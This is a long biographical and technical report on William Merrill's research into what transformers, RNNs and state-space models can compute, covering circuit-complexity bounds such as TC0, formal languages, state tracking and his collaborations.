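# William Merrill and the study of what neural networks can compute

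## The research community and Merrill's collaborations

William Merrill is a computer scientist who studies what neural networks, particularly language models, can and cannot compute. He is an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and works part-time at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, according to TTIC's *Dr. William Merrill*. His field is small and lies between theoretical computer science and computational linguistics. Its researchers treat a neural network as a kind of programmable computer and ask what it could do if its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could be set to any values. David Chiang, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame, phrased the question as "What kinds of functions can it compute?" in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*.

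The question became pressing with the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a text at once, so engineers can spread the work over many processors and build very large models. Some researchers began to wonder whether this parallelism limits what transformers can compute, and in much of his work Merrill tries to determine exactly what those limits are.

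### Languages, machines and circuits

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. One example is parity, the set of all strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. Recognizing a language means deciding whether a given string belongs to it. A language is regular if a finite automaton can recognize it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the string once and updates its state after each symbol. Parity is regular because the machine needs only two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number, and it switches between them at every 1. The language $a^nb^n$, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, is not regular, because the machine would have to count the a's, and that count can grow without limit.

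Formal languages suit this research because there is an exact answer to whether a string belongs to a language, and because theorists have spent decades ranking languages by difficulty. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* points out that the theorems concern recognizers, but experimenters often test networks on a related task, such as predicting the next symbol, which does not quite test the theorems.

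This report distinguishes expressivity from learnability. Expressivity is the set of functions that an architecture can compute for some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. Learnability concerns the functions that training is likely to find. *Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, describes a case in which transformers were slow to learn something they could express. Gail Weiss, a researcher who works on automata and neural networks, had trained small transformers on two easy languages: "copy", in which a string appears twice in a row, and "pairs", in which every symbol appears doubled. The transformers learned each language quickly on its own. When Weiss mixed the two, with a token at the front of each string to mark its language, the network took about eight times as long to learn copying. Training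 first on copying alone removed most of the delay. Expressivity was not the obstacle, because the seminar's participants could sketch simple transformers for both languages by hand.

This affects how much we can learn about a real model from a theorem. A proof that transformers can solve a problem does not mean that training will produce one that does. A proof that they cannot solve it applies to every trained model, but shows only that each will get some inputs wrong. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that a transformer might still handle special cases of such a problem well.

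The most useful way to measure what transformers can compute has come from circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple logic gates can compute. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output, which corresponds to running time on a parallel machine. The smallest relevant class, AC0, contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. An AC0 circuit can check whether a string contains two 1s in a row by using one AND gate for each neighbouring pair and one OR gate over the results. Complexity theorists proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

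TC0 also allows majority gates. One such gate can decide whether more than half of the input bits are 1s, and a few layers of them can count the 1s exactly, which is enough to compute parity. NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. These circuits can simulate any finite automaton. They treat each symbol as a small table that gives the next state for every current state, then merge neighbouring tables in pairs and repeat this until one table remains for the whole string. A string of 1,024 symbols takes ten rounds of merging, while an automaton would take 1,024 steps.

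Everything in AC0 is in TC0, and everything in TC0 is in NC1. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is an open problem. The mathematician Howard Straubing reminded the seminar of this in a tutorial, according to Barcelo and colleagues. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller, and any claim that transformers cannot simulate some automaton because they are limited to TC0 depends on that belief.

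### Stacks and counters

Merrill's publication list begins in 2018 with a talk at an undergraduate linguistics conference in Toronto and a more substantial project at Yale. Yiding Hao and Merrill were equal first authors on the Yale project, and the group included the computer scientist Dana Angluin and the linguist Robert Frank. They wanted to know whether a neural network would learn to use a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first out. Stacks matter to linguists because a finite automaton with a stack can follow nested structure, such as clauses inside clauses.

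In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) used a stack that an earlier team had designed to be trainable by ordinary methods. Each item on the stack is a vector with a strength between 0 and 1. At every step, a controller network outputs a vector to push, the strength to give it, and the amount of strength to pop. Popping reduces the strength of the top item first, then that of the item below. Reading returns a weighted sum of the top vectors, up to a total strength of 1. For example, if the top item has strength 0.6 and the next has 0.9, the controller receives 0.6 of the top vector plus 0.4 of the next.

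With a simple controller that had no memory of its own, the median network of ten scored 100% on reversing strings about twice as long as those in training. Diagrams of its activity show it using the stack as hoped, pushing the whole input and then popping it back out. The stack made little difference when the controller was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent network of the time, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries its own memory forward. Median accuracy on reversing the longer strings was 71.0% with the stack and 68.6% without it. On predicting closing brackets, the figures were 86.8% and 85.8%. Even the simple controller never popped anything on the bracket task, and used the top of the stack as a scratchpad.

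Hao and colleagues blamed the training data and the optimizer. Few training examples require full use of a stack, so small improvements to ordinary memory help sooner. A stack algorithm works only once nearly all of it is in place. The networks were tiny (the LSTM's state had ten numbers) and each training set had only 800 examples, so the result is weak evidence about stacks in larger networks trained on more data. But it shows a gap between expressivity and learnability in Merrill's first work on the subject. Later research on stack memory, such as *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023), cites the paper.

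Merrill went from Yale to a two-year fellowship at Ai2, and the main product of the early part of it was a classification of recurrent networks. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, brought together Weiss, then at the Technion in Israel, with Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz, Noah Smith and Eran Yahav. Their starting point was an idealization from Merrill's own *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), in whose acknowledgements he thanks Angluin and Frank. Take a network $M$ with parameters $\theta$, multiply all the parameters by a number $N$, and let $N$ grow without limit:

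$$\text{s-}M_\theta(x) = \lim_{N\to\infty} M_{N\theta}(x)$$

Merrill and his co-authors call a network saturated when every smooth activation function in it has turned into a step function. The network is then a discrete machine that researchers can analyze with automata theory.

They then measured saturated networks in two ways. Space complexity is the number of bits needed to distinguish all the internal configurations a network can reach on inputs up to length $n$. A network with constant space is equivalent to a finite automaton. Space proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a few counters, and space proportional to $n$ can store the entire input. The other measure is whether a network is rationally recurrent, meaning that weighted finite automata can compute its state. Such an automaton has a number on each transition, multiplies the numbers along each path that fits the string, and adds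 up the products.

By these measures, the Elman RNN (the oldest and simplest design) and the GRU (a variant of the LSTM with fewer parts) have constant space and are rational. The QRNN, a variant of the LSTM that needs less computation, has logarithmic space and is also rational. The LSTM has logarithmic space but is not rational, which nobody had proved before.

The proof uses a simple function that maps a string of $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's to $i-j$, or to 0 if $i-j$ is negative. Its values form an infinite table with a row for each $i$ and a column for each $j$. By a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute a function only if the function's table has finite rank, meaning that a finite set of rows generates all the others. In this table, every entry on or above the diagonal is 0 and every entry below it is positive, so no row after the first is a combination of earlier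 rows. The rank is therefore infinite, and no weighted automaton can compute the function. An LSTM can compute it easily, because the gate that controls its counter depends on the previous state and can stop the subtraction when the count reaches zero.

A QRNN's gates depend only on the last few input tokens, so the network can count but its gates cannot respond to the count. Merrill and colleagues used this limitation to separate QRNNs from LSTMs, using the language of strings that begin with a matched block $a^nb^n$ ($n \geq 1$) and continue in any way. An LSTM can detect the match when it occurs and remember that it occurred. For the single-layer QRNN, they constructed pairs of strings, one in the language and one outside it, that leave the network in the same final state, so no further processing of that state can tell them apart.

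They also trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on strings of length 64. In the main text's results (an appendix has an updated set), the LSTM recognized this language without error, and the single-layer QRNN did no better than always guessing the more common answer. A two-layer QRNN also succeeded, as the theory predicted. This limits how far the hierarchy applies in practice, where networks have many layers. It also remained a conjecture, supported by experiments, that the results for saturated networks carry over to ordinary ones. Still, the paper set a pattern that Merrill has followed since: prove a separation on an idealized network, find a small language that demonstrates it, and check whether it holds for trained networks.

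### The meeting with Sabharwal and the doctorate with Linzen

An appendix to the 2020 paper contained a first attempt to apply the same analysis to attention, the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on others. But counters and automata read a string in order, unlike transformers. According to Quanta Magazine, a way around this problem emerged in 2021, when Merrill, shortly before leaving Ai2, began talking with Ashish Sabharwal, a researcher there who had studied complexity theory before moving into AI. Sabharwal recalled thinking that "there must be some limitations that one can just nail down." Circuit complexity was the obvious tool, since theorists already used it to study parallel computation and had recently applied it to simplified transformers. The collaboration led to the proof that a transformer that has to answer at once cannot solve any problem outside TC0. Sabharwal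 has been Merrill's most regular co-author since.

Merrill did his doctorate at New York University under Tal Linzen, who studies language in both people and machines. The 2018 stack paper had already modelled one of its tasks, choosing between "has" and "have" after a long subject, on a study by Linzen and colleagues. On his homepage, Merrill credits both Linzen and Sabharwal for the doctoral work. Merrill (2025) announced his dissertation defence for 16 June 2025. He then took a postdoctoral post at Ai2, followed by the appointment at TTIC. In October 2026 TTIC reported that he had won a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, "to decode AI reasoning".

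Merrill also worked with Linzen on whether a system can acquire meaning from text alone, which some linguists and philosophers doubt. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), by Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen, gives a theoretical argument that the statistics of text contain information about at least one part of meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "She bought a red car" entails "She bought a car", so a speaker who avoids redundancy would not say the second straight after the first. If writers always avoid redundancy, and a model perfectly predicts how likely sentences are to occur together, entailment should be recoverable from the model's probabilities.

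Both conditions are strong, and Merrill and colleagues later found a problem with the one about writers. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on real language models and many datasets. A test much like the theoretical one detected entailment well above chance, though not perfectly. But it worked in the opposite direction, with the pattern that should have counted against entailment counting for it. Merrill and colleagues went back to the derivation and concluded that it had not allowed for how redundant human writing is. The broad claim that models learn some semantics by predicting text still held, but the mechanism that the 2022 theory proposed for it was at least partly wrong.

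### FLaNN, Dagstuhl and Yale

The people in these collaborations belong to a community now known as FLaNN, short for Formal Languages and Neural Networks. The name comes from an online discussion group that emerged in 2021 and has held weekly virtual seminars. In October 2022, Weiss described growing the group on the chat platform Discord with several co-organizers over the previous year. The name has since spread to the field as a whole, as in the abstract of a talk at VMCAI 2026, a conference on program verification. Merrill's documented connection to FLaNN is through his co-authors, including Weiss, and he does not appear as a founder.

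His part in the Dagstuhl seminar is much clearer, as he gave one of its four tutorials. Schloss Dagstuhl is a German centre that hosts week-long meetings in computer science, and from 6 to 11 July 2025 it brought together 27 people to discuss the theory of neural language models. Pablo Barceló, Chiang, George Cybenko and Lena Strobl organized the seminar, and Frank, Weiss, Smith and Sabharwal, who had all worked with Merrill, attended. His tutorial covered two ways to exceed the limits of TC0. The first was chain of thought, the tokens that a model generates and takes as input before it gives its answer. The second was the linear RNN, a recurrent network whose state update is linear in the previous state, which makes it easier to run in parallel.

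Merrill also took part in working groups on chain of thought and on uniformity. Uniformity concerns whether a proof that "a transformer" can recognize a language requires one fixed transformer to handle inputs of every length, or lets the network change as the inputs get longer. Published results differ on this, which makes them hard to compare. The uniformity group proposed splitting a transformer into a schema and a list of parameters. The schema specifies how features such as numerical precision or width may grow with the input, and a separate rule limits how hard the parameters may be to compute for each length. The group also required a transformer built for long strings to be right on short ones, a condition that doesn't apply to circuits because each circuit takes inputs of only one length. Uniformity matters in practice because if no single fixed transformer can recognize a language,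 no amount of training on short strings will produce one that works at every length.

Barcelo and colleagues report that a group at Dagstuhl, which included Smith, Sabharwal and Weiss, compared language model research with most sciences, where theory yields hypotheses, experiments test them and the theory changes. The group thought this loop was not yet well established for language models because large-scale experiments are mostly run to improve benchmark scores. One participant proposed discussing how to convince engineers that theory matters at all.

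FLaNN announced its first in-person workshop for 11–13 May 2026 at Yale, where Merrill had started out. He may well have missed it, because he is listed as a confirmed speaker at the FLARE Workshop (*Fundamental principles of Learning And REpresentation*), scheduled for the same three days at EPFL in Lausanne.

### Teaching material and younger colleagues

Newcomers to this field have a lot to learn, since few linguists know circuit complexity and few complexity theorists have trained a neural network. Merrill has written for them several times. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), a set of his lecture notes, covers the automata theory behind the recurrent-network results. It shows, for instance, how to "compile" a small weighted automaton into the equations of an RNN, and leaves the reader to extend the automaton from single tokens to pairs. Merrill's CV lists him as an invited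 speaker in 2023 at Developments in Language Theory and at ICGI, conferences whose audiences come from formal language theory.

The later material is joint work. Ryan Cotterell's group at ETH Zürich worked with Strobl and Merrill on *Computational Expressivity of Neural Language Models*, a tutorial at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. That year, Strobl, Merrill, Weiss, Chiang and Angluin published a survey of what transformers can express. *The Transformer Cookbook*, published in the journal *TMLR* in 2026, collects techniques for writing an algorithm directly into a transformer's parameters, without training. ML Anthology lists nine authors, with Andy Yang first, Chiang last and Merrill in the middle. Llarena (2025), another of the nine, shared a post in October 2025 that offered the book and invited readers to FLaNN's weekly seminars.

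Merrill is only starting out as a supervisor. His homepage invited applications from doctoral students who would begin at TTIC in 2026. TTIC's list of doctoral students, *PhD Candidates*, gives an adviser for each student, and Merrill is not among the advisers.

The younger researchers on Merrill's papers are therefore best described as co-authors. Jackson Petty worked with him and Sabharwal on state-space models, a family that includes many linear RNNs. Nikolaos Tsilivis, a doctoral student from New York University who has worked at TTIC with Nati Srebro, wrote two earlier papers with Merrill, one of them on extracting finite automata from trained RNNs. Yanhong Li, a University of Chicago student for whom TTIC lists four other advisers, is first author of a 2026 paper on chain of thought with Anej Svete of ETH Zürich, Sabharwal and Merrill. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State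 Tracking in Language Models* (2026) already cites it.

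## The TC0 upper bound on transformers

Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to analyze. For each position in a text, an attention head scores the other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of their vectors. Real transformers calculate the weights with the softmax function, which gives every position some weight. The first proofs of what transformers cannot do replaced softmax with a simpler function. Merrill and his co-authors then showed that a limit remained in models closer to real transformers.

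### From hard attention to saturated attention

In 2020 Michael Hahn studied hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score, or on the leftmost one if several tie. He proved that such transformers cannot recognize parity or the language of balanced brackets. Hahn adapted a classical proof that parity is outside AC0, according to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a 2024 survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues. The idea is to fix some of the input bits so that the output no longer depends on the others, which can never happen with parity.

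Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank, who had worked with Merrill on stacks at Yale, extended Hahn's result from particular languages to a whole class. They proved that every language a hard-attention transformer can recognize is in AC0. Their proof relies on the fact that, on an input of $n$ tokens, each position needs to store only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith thought hard attention too restrictive because trained transformers can count by spreading their attention evenly, which a hard-attention head cannot do. The paper uses saturated attention, which averages equally over all the positions that tie for the highest score. For example, scores of 5, 2, 5 and 1 give weights of ½, 0, ½ and 0. Softmax becomes this rule in the same large-parameter limit that Merrill had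 applied to recurrent networks.

A transformer with just one saturated attention head can recognize the majority language, the strings in which more than half the symbols are 1s, which no AC0 circuit family can recognize. The head scores all positions equally to compute the fraction of 1s, and the transformer then checks whether that fraction is more than half. Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on this language, using strings that averaged 50 symbols, and tested them on strings averaging up to 250. The version without positional information generalized best, and the standard positional encoding seemed to hurt generalization.

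The power of saturated attention depends on the type of number used. With exact fractions, and almost no restriction on the functions between attention layers, a single head can recognize any language, including languages that no computer can decide. The construction gives position $i$ the value $1/p_i$ if it holds a 1, where $p_i$ is the $i$th prime, and 0 otherwise. For the string 101 the sum is $1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10$. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, the first and third primes, so the 1s are in positions 1 and 3. One vector now contains the whole string, and the next function can output the right answer.

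Merrill and colleagues considered this unrealistic and switched to floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of 2. Every value then fits in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, and TC0 circuits can simulate the transformer. But the method could not handle softmax, which involves exponentials. It also gave only non-uniform TC0, in which the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated.

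### The proof for log precision

Merrill and Sabharwal removed both limitations in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022; journal version 2023). They assumed log precision, meaning that on an input of $n$ tokens, every number inside the transformer has at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$, and the functions inside each layer need no more memory than that. A number of this size can store a position in the text but not the whole text. Attention may follow any rule that fits these limits, including softmax.

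The proof converts the transformer into a circuit one layer at a time, mostly using lookup tables. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can use one AND gate to detect each input and one OR gate to compute each bit of output. With a row of NOT gates, this gives a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size for any such function. For example, if $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 2$, the function takes 20 bits and its table has about a million entries.

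An attention head at position $i$ computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i, h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i, h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $s$ gives the weights before scaling, and dividing by $Z_i$ makes them add up to 1. The circuit reproduces a layer in five steps:

1. Lookup tables compute $s(h_i, h_j)$ for all pairs of positions at once.
2. A threshold circuit adds up the results to get $Z_i$. (A threshold gate checks whether at least $k$ of its inputs are 1s, and TC0 can use such gates freely.)
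3. Lookup tables compute every term of the first sum.
4. A threshold circuit adds up those terms.
5. A lookup table applies the rest of the layer to the outputs of the heads.

Lookup tables fail for the two sums, because $n$ numbers together have far too many possible values. But complexity theorists already knew how to add $n$ numbers with threshold gates at some constant depth $d_\oplus$. A layer therefore has depth $9 + 2d_\oplus$, and a transformer with $d$ layers has depth

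$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

where the first 3 is for reading in the tokens. A given model has the same number of layers for every input, so the depth of the circuit stays constant as the input grows, which puts the transformer in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a machine whose memory grows only as $\log n$ can write out the circuit for any input length $n$, which makes the bound uniform. Without uniformity, a circuit family can contain the answer to an undecidable question for each $n$, so comparing it with ordinary classes of algorithms makes little sense.

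In *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, Strobl (2023) then showed that the earlier TC0 bound for saturated attention also holds for uniform circuits. This did not follow from the log-precision theorem, because the two results rest on different assumptions about attention and the functions inside a layer. Strobl's circuit finds the highest attention score, sets the vectors at all lower-scoring positions to zero, adds up the rest and divides by the number of positions tied for that score.

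### The bound as a logic

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, restated the bound in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". They added a majority quantifier, written $\mathsf{M}$, which means "for at least half of the positions". The language $a^m b^m$ shows how it works:

$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j) \;\wedge\; \neg\exists k,\ell.\,\big(a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\big)$$

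Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express everything that a given log-precision transformer computes, on inputs of every length. An example of a sentence in this logic is "at least half of the symbols are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a", which is true of strings made of a's followed by equally many b's. To prove the result, they tightened the uniformity condition on the circuits and then used a 1990 theorem by David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing, which shows that the resulting version of TC0 is equivalent to this logic.

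Oddly, this means a transformer's whole computation reduces to one long division. For any input, simple formulas define two integers $a$ and $b$ such that the transformer's yes-or-no answer is a particular bit of $a/b$, rounded down. Every such transformer can be translated into a logical sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many such sentences have no equivalent transformer, so the bound is probably not tight.

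Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can evaluate TC0 circuits given as part of the input. A transformer with $2d$ layers can read a description of any threshold circuit of depth $d$, followed by a string, and output what the circuit would. They later proved, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), that transformers match TC0 exactly if they receive enough blank tokens.

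### What the bound rules out

Most of the practical consequences depend on unproved conjectures. One is that TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 in turn lies inside L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$, and L lies inside P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ too, but nobody has proved it. The table lists problems that no log-precision transformer can solve on all inputs under each assumption.

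| Assumption | Problems out of reach |
|---|---|
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Evaluating a true-or-false formula; the S5 word problem |
| NC1 ≠ L | Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network |
| L ≠ P | Solving linear equations; deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string |
| None | Computing the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant without the minus signs) |

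The TC0 bound applies only to transformers that answer in a single pass. It doesn't cover a transformer that can reread its own output, which is how chain of thought can escape it. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that transformers are "quite weak" if "you just expect an immediate answer".

### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal thought the limitation came from parallelism, the property that had made transformers successful. With enough processors, a computer can solve any TC0 problem in constant time, and the designers of the transformer had wanted as much parallelism as possible. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore proposed "speculatively" that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer "will obey limitations similar to it", and called this the parallelism tradeoff. They added that the tradeoff suggests "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm", because developers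 need parallelism to train very large models. They also mentioned that the restriction might help learning by leaving fewer functions to choose from, but said they had no evidence for this.

The conjecture is hard to test because "as parallelizable" has no exact definition. If it means constant time on parallel threshold gates, the claim is true by the definition of TC0. The conjecture is more informative about architectures slightly less parallel than the transformer, which might be able to compute much more while running only a little slower.

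### Why published results seem to conflict

Some papers prove that transformers cannot recognize parity, and others prove that they can. The 2024 survey lists the assumptions behind each result, which resolves most of the contradictions. Hahn's second theorem, as David Chiang summarized it at Dagstuhl according to Barcelo and colleagues, applies to softmax attention when the functions inside the transformer are smooth enough and its position encodings are bounded. Changing one symbol of an input of length $n$ then changes the output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. But changing one symbol always changes the parity of a string, so the gap between the outputs for "yes" and "no" shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.

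In 2022 Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed two softmax transformers that recognize parity. Strobl and colleagues explain that each construction drops one of Hahn's conditions. One keeps the functions smooth but becomes less and less confident in its answers. The other stays confident by using layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector, without the small constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero. Strobl and colleagues knew of no implementation that omits this constant. Both constructions also encode whether each position is odd or even.

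Experiments can conflict in the same way. One team found that transformers generalized poorly on brackets nested more than one level deep, but another reported strong generalization after encoding each position as a fraction of the total length. The second team also used an easier measure of success, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference.

Strobl and colleagues sort the results into three levels of power. Hard-attention transformers stay within AC0, and transformers that can take unlimited intermediate steps are as powerful as any computer. Transformers with softmax or saturated attention apparently fall between AC0 and TC0, and are the least well understood.

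### Rival characterizations

TC0 is only an upper bound, and other researchers have looked for exact descriptions. In 2023, Angluin, Chiang and Andy Yang found one for transformers with hard attention in which each position attends only to earlier positions and ties go to the rightmost position. Without position encodings, these transformers recognize exactly the languages definable in first-order logic without majority quantifiers. Linear temporal logic, which describes sequences with operators such as "since" and "until", defines the same languages. These languages are called star-free, and their automata cannot count in cycles, so parity is not one of them. Periodic position encodings such as sines also let the transformers test, for example, whether a position is even.

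Li and Cotterell (2026) studied transformers whose softmax attention uses a fixed number of bits. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, they showed that these transformers recognize only languages whose automata never return to a state after leaving it. Such an automaton can remember that an a has occurred, but not whether an a or a b occurred more recently, because that answer may keep changing. The result depends on the details of rounding. Another group found that a transformer that adds floating-point numbers from left to right can recognize some star-free languages outside this class.

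C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, corresponds to a model between fixed and log precision. The model has fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention, so it can count over long inputs. The only regular languages C-RASP can express are some of the star-free ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* treats C-RASP as describing the problems on which transformers are thought to generalize to longer inputs. If that is right, C-RASP is a better guide than TC0 to what a trained model will do. TC0 is still the safer bound for proving impossibility, because it also covers stronger models.

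### Objections to the framework

The theorem concerns inputs of unbounded length, but every real model has a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer might easily solve short instances of the problems their bound rules out. Strobl and colleagues defend studying unbounded inputs because a fixed maximum makes every language finite and erases the differences between classes, and because practical limits keep rising (they cite GPT-4 Turbo, which could take 128,000 tokens). They also point out that transformers already fail to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. This is good evidence that theory can matter at modest lengths, but it doesn't support the TC0 bound, since parity is in TC0. To support the bound, researchers need failures on problems thought to lie outside TC0.

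The bound also concerns exact answers, and a model that is right 99% of the time may be good enough. Merrill and Sabharwal respond that the limits often extend to approximate answers, but only for problems where complexity theorists have proved that approximation is also hard.

Log precision can also be criticized because real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. Merrill and Sabharwal defend it by showing that fixed precision prevents a head from attending evenly to a long enough input. Such a head gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough. With $p$ bits, a head can attend to at most $2^{2^p}$ positions. For ordinary 16-bit numbers, they put the practical limit at about $10^8$ tokens, so a model of real transformers should allow even attention. With 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to about 2,000, which could matter in practice.

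*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) largely settled whether more precision would break the bound. Softmax transformers stay in TC0 even when the number of bits grows polynomially with the input length, and saturated ones stay there with no rounding at all. The earlier construction with primes exceeded the bound only because the functions between its attention layers could compute anything. So the bound does not depend on log precision, although finer classifications within TC0 clearly depend on how the arithmetic works.

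These theorems do not address learnability, which makes it the hardest objection to answer. Merrill and Sabharwal once suggested using transformers to test conjectures in complexity theory. If a trained transformer generalized perfectly on a problem thought to be outside TC0, that would hint that the problem is in TC0. A failure would reveal little, because training might have missed a solution that exists.

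The learnability group at Dagstuhl began from the same gap. Barcelo and colleagues report that its members asked which tasks the algorithms engineers already use can learn, rather than looking for an algorithm that can learn a given task. The group guessed that when a transformer can solve a problem in several ways, training favours the least sharp solution, meaning the one whose error rises least after a small change to its parameters. To test this, they proposed building transformers for the same automaton by different methods (one layer per symbol, a logarithmic number of layers, or a constant number where possible), then changing the parameters slightly and measuring how much the error rises. They doubted that sharpness fully explained what training finds, because the choice of data or starting point might still lead it to a sharp solution.

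The Dagstuhl group that found the feedback between theory and experiment too weak also listed impossibility proofs among the things theorists can offer, since these can help engineers avoid trying to build what cannot work. The TC0 bound is one such proof, but it is stated in terms of input length, while engineers plan around computing budgets. In a tutorial at the same seminar, Clayton Sanford of Google asked how theorists could state their results in terms of those budgets instead.

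## State tracking as a test of architectures

Most problems that the TC0 bound puts out of reach seem remote from language. The S5 word problem is closer because it is a formal version of state tracking, which readers do whenever they follow a series of changes and work out the final state. Merrill and his co-authors used state tracking to test whether the transformer's rivals could compute more than transformers can, and designers of new architectures have since adopted the same test.

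### Word problems

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone makes three swaps.

| Step | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | B E A D C |

Reversing the order of the last two swaps gives B C E D A, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final order.

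The formal version treats each update as an element of a monoid, a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements and one element that changes nothing. The word problem is to compute the product of a sequence of elements. A light switch gives a monoid with two elements, "flip" and "leave alone", and its word problem is parity. The cups give S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. (A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse that undoes it.)

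The S5 word problem is NC1-complete, which means that it is in NC1 and that an AC0 circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. David Mix Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem is NC1-complete for every finite group that is not solvable. Unlike S5, a solvable group breaks down into layers within which order does not matter, so a circuit can handle each layer by counting.

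Barrington's proof uses permutations to simulate logic gates. The product $aba^{-1}b^{-1}$ is the identity whenever $a$ or $b$ is the identity, but in S5 it can be a different permutation when neither is, so it works like an AND gate. In a solvable group, nesting such products deeply enough always gives the identity, so the construction fails.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, used this algebra to study how a transformer with few layers could reproduce an automaton that takes thousands of steps. They proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for any automaton, because the model can combine neighbouring updates in pairs. Solvable automata need only a constant number of layers. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that these automata break down into simple counters and memory units, and one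 transformer layer can simulate each. For other automata, including S5, no constant number of layers is enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on many automata and found that the models learned such shortcuts. But the shortcuts were brittle and often failed on sequences longer than those in training.

### The illusion of state

A recurrent network updates a state at every token, so it seems made for this task. Advocates of state-space models had suggested that these newer recurrent networks shared the advantage. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two prominent members of the family, S4 and Mamba, are in TC0 just as transformers are. Both compute their state $h_i$ from the previous state and the current input $x_i$:

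$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

The second form comes from applying the rule repeatedly. TC0 circuits can add up the terms, so the hard part is computing the products of the transition matrices $A$. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix. Mamba's matrix varies with the input but is diagonal, so each product only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, so they are poorly suited to tracking the cups, where the order of the moves matters.

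Letting the whole matrix depend on the input solves this problem. Merrill and colleagues called this model IDS4, for input-dependent S4. To track the cups, each $A_i$ would be the 5×5 matrix that performs one swap, and the product of the matrices would give the final order. One such layer can recognize any regular language. A computer can still multiply the matrices in pairs, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Applying a nonlinear function at each update would also work, but it would make the model much harder to parallelize.

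Merrill and colleagues connected S5 to a familiar task by encoding it in chess. They found a sequence of twelve legal moves that swaps two pieces, with the opponent making half of the moves by stepping back and forth. A program that can always work out the final board can therefore solve S5. The proof requires a notation that gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the problem easier, so the difficulty of a real task can depend on its notation.

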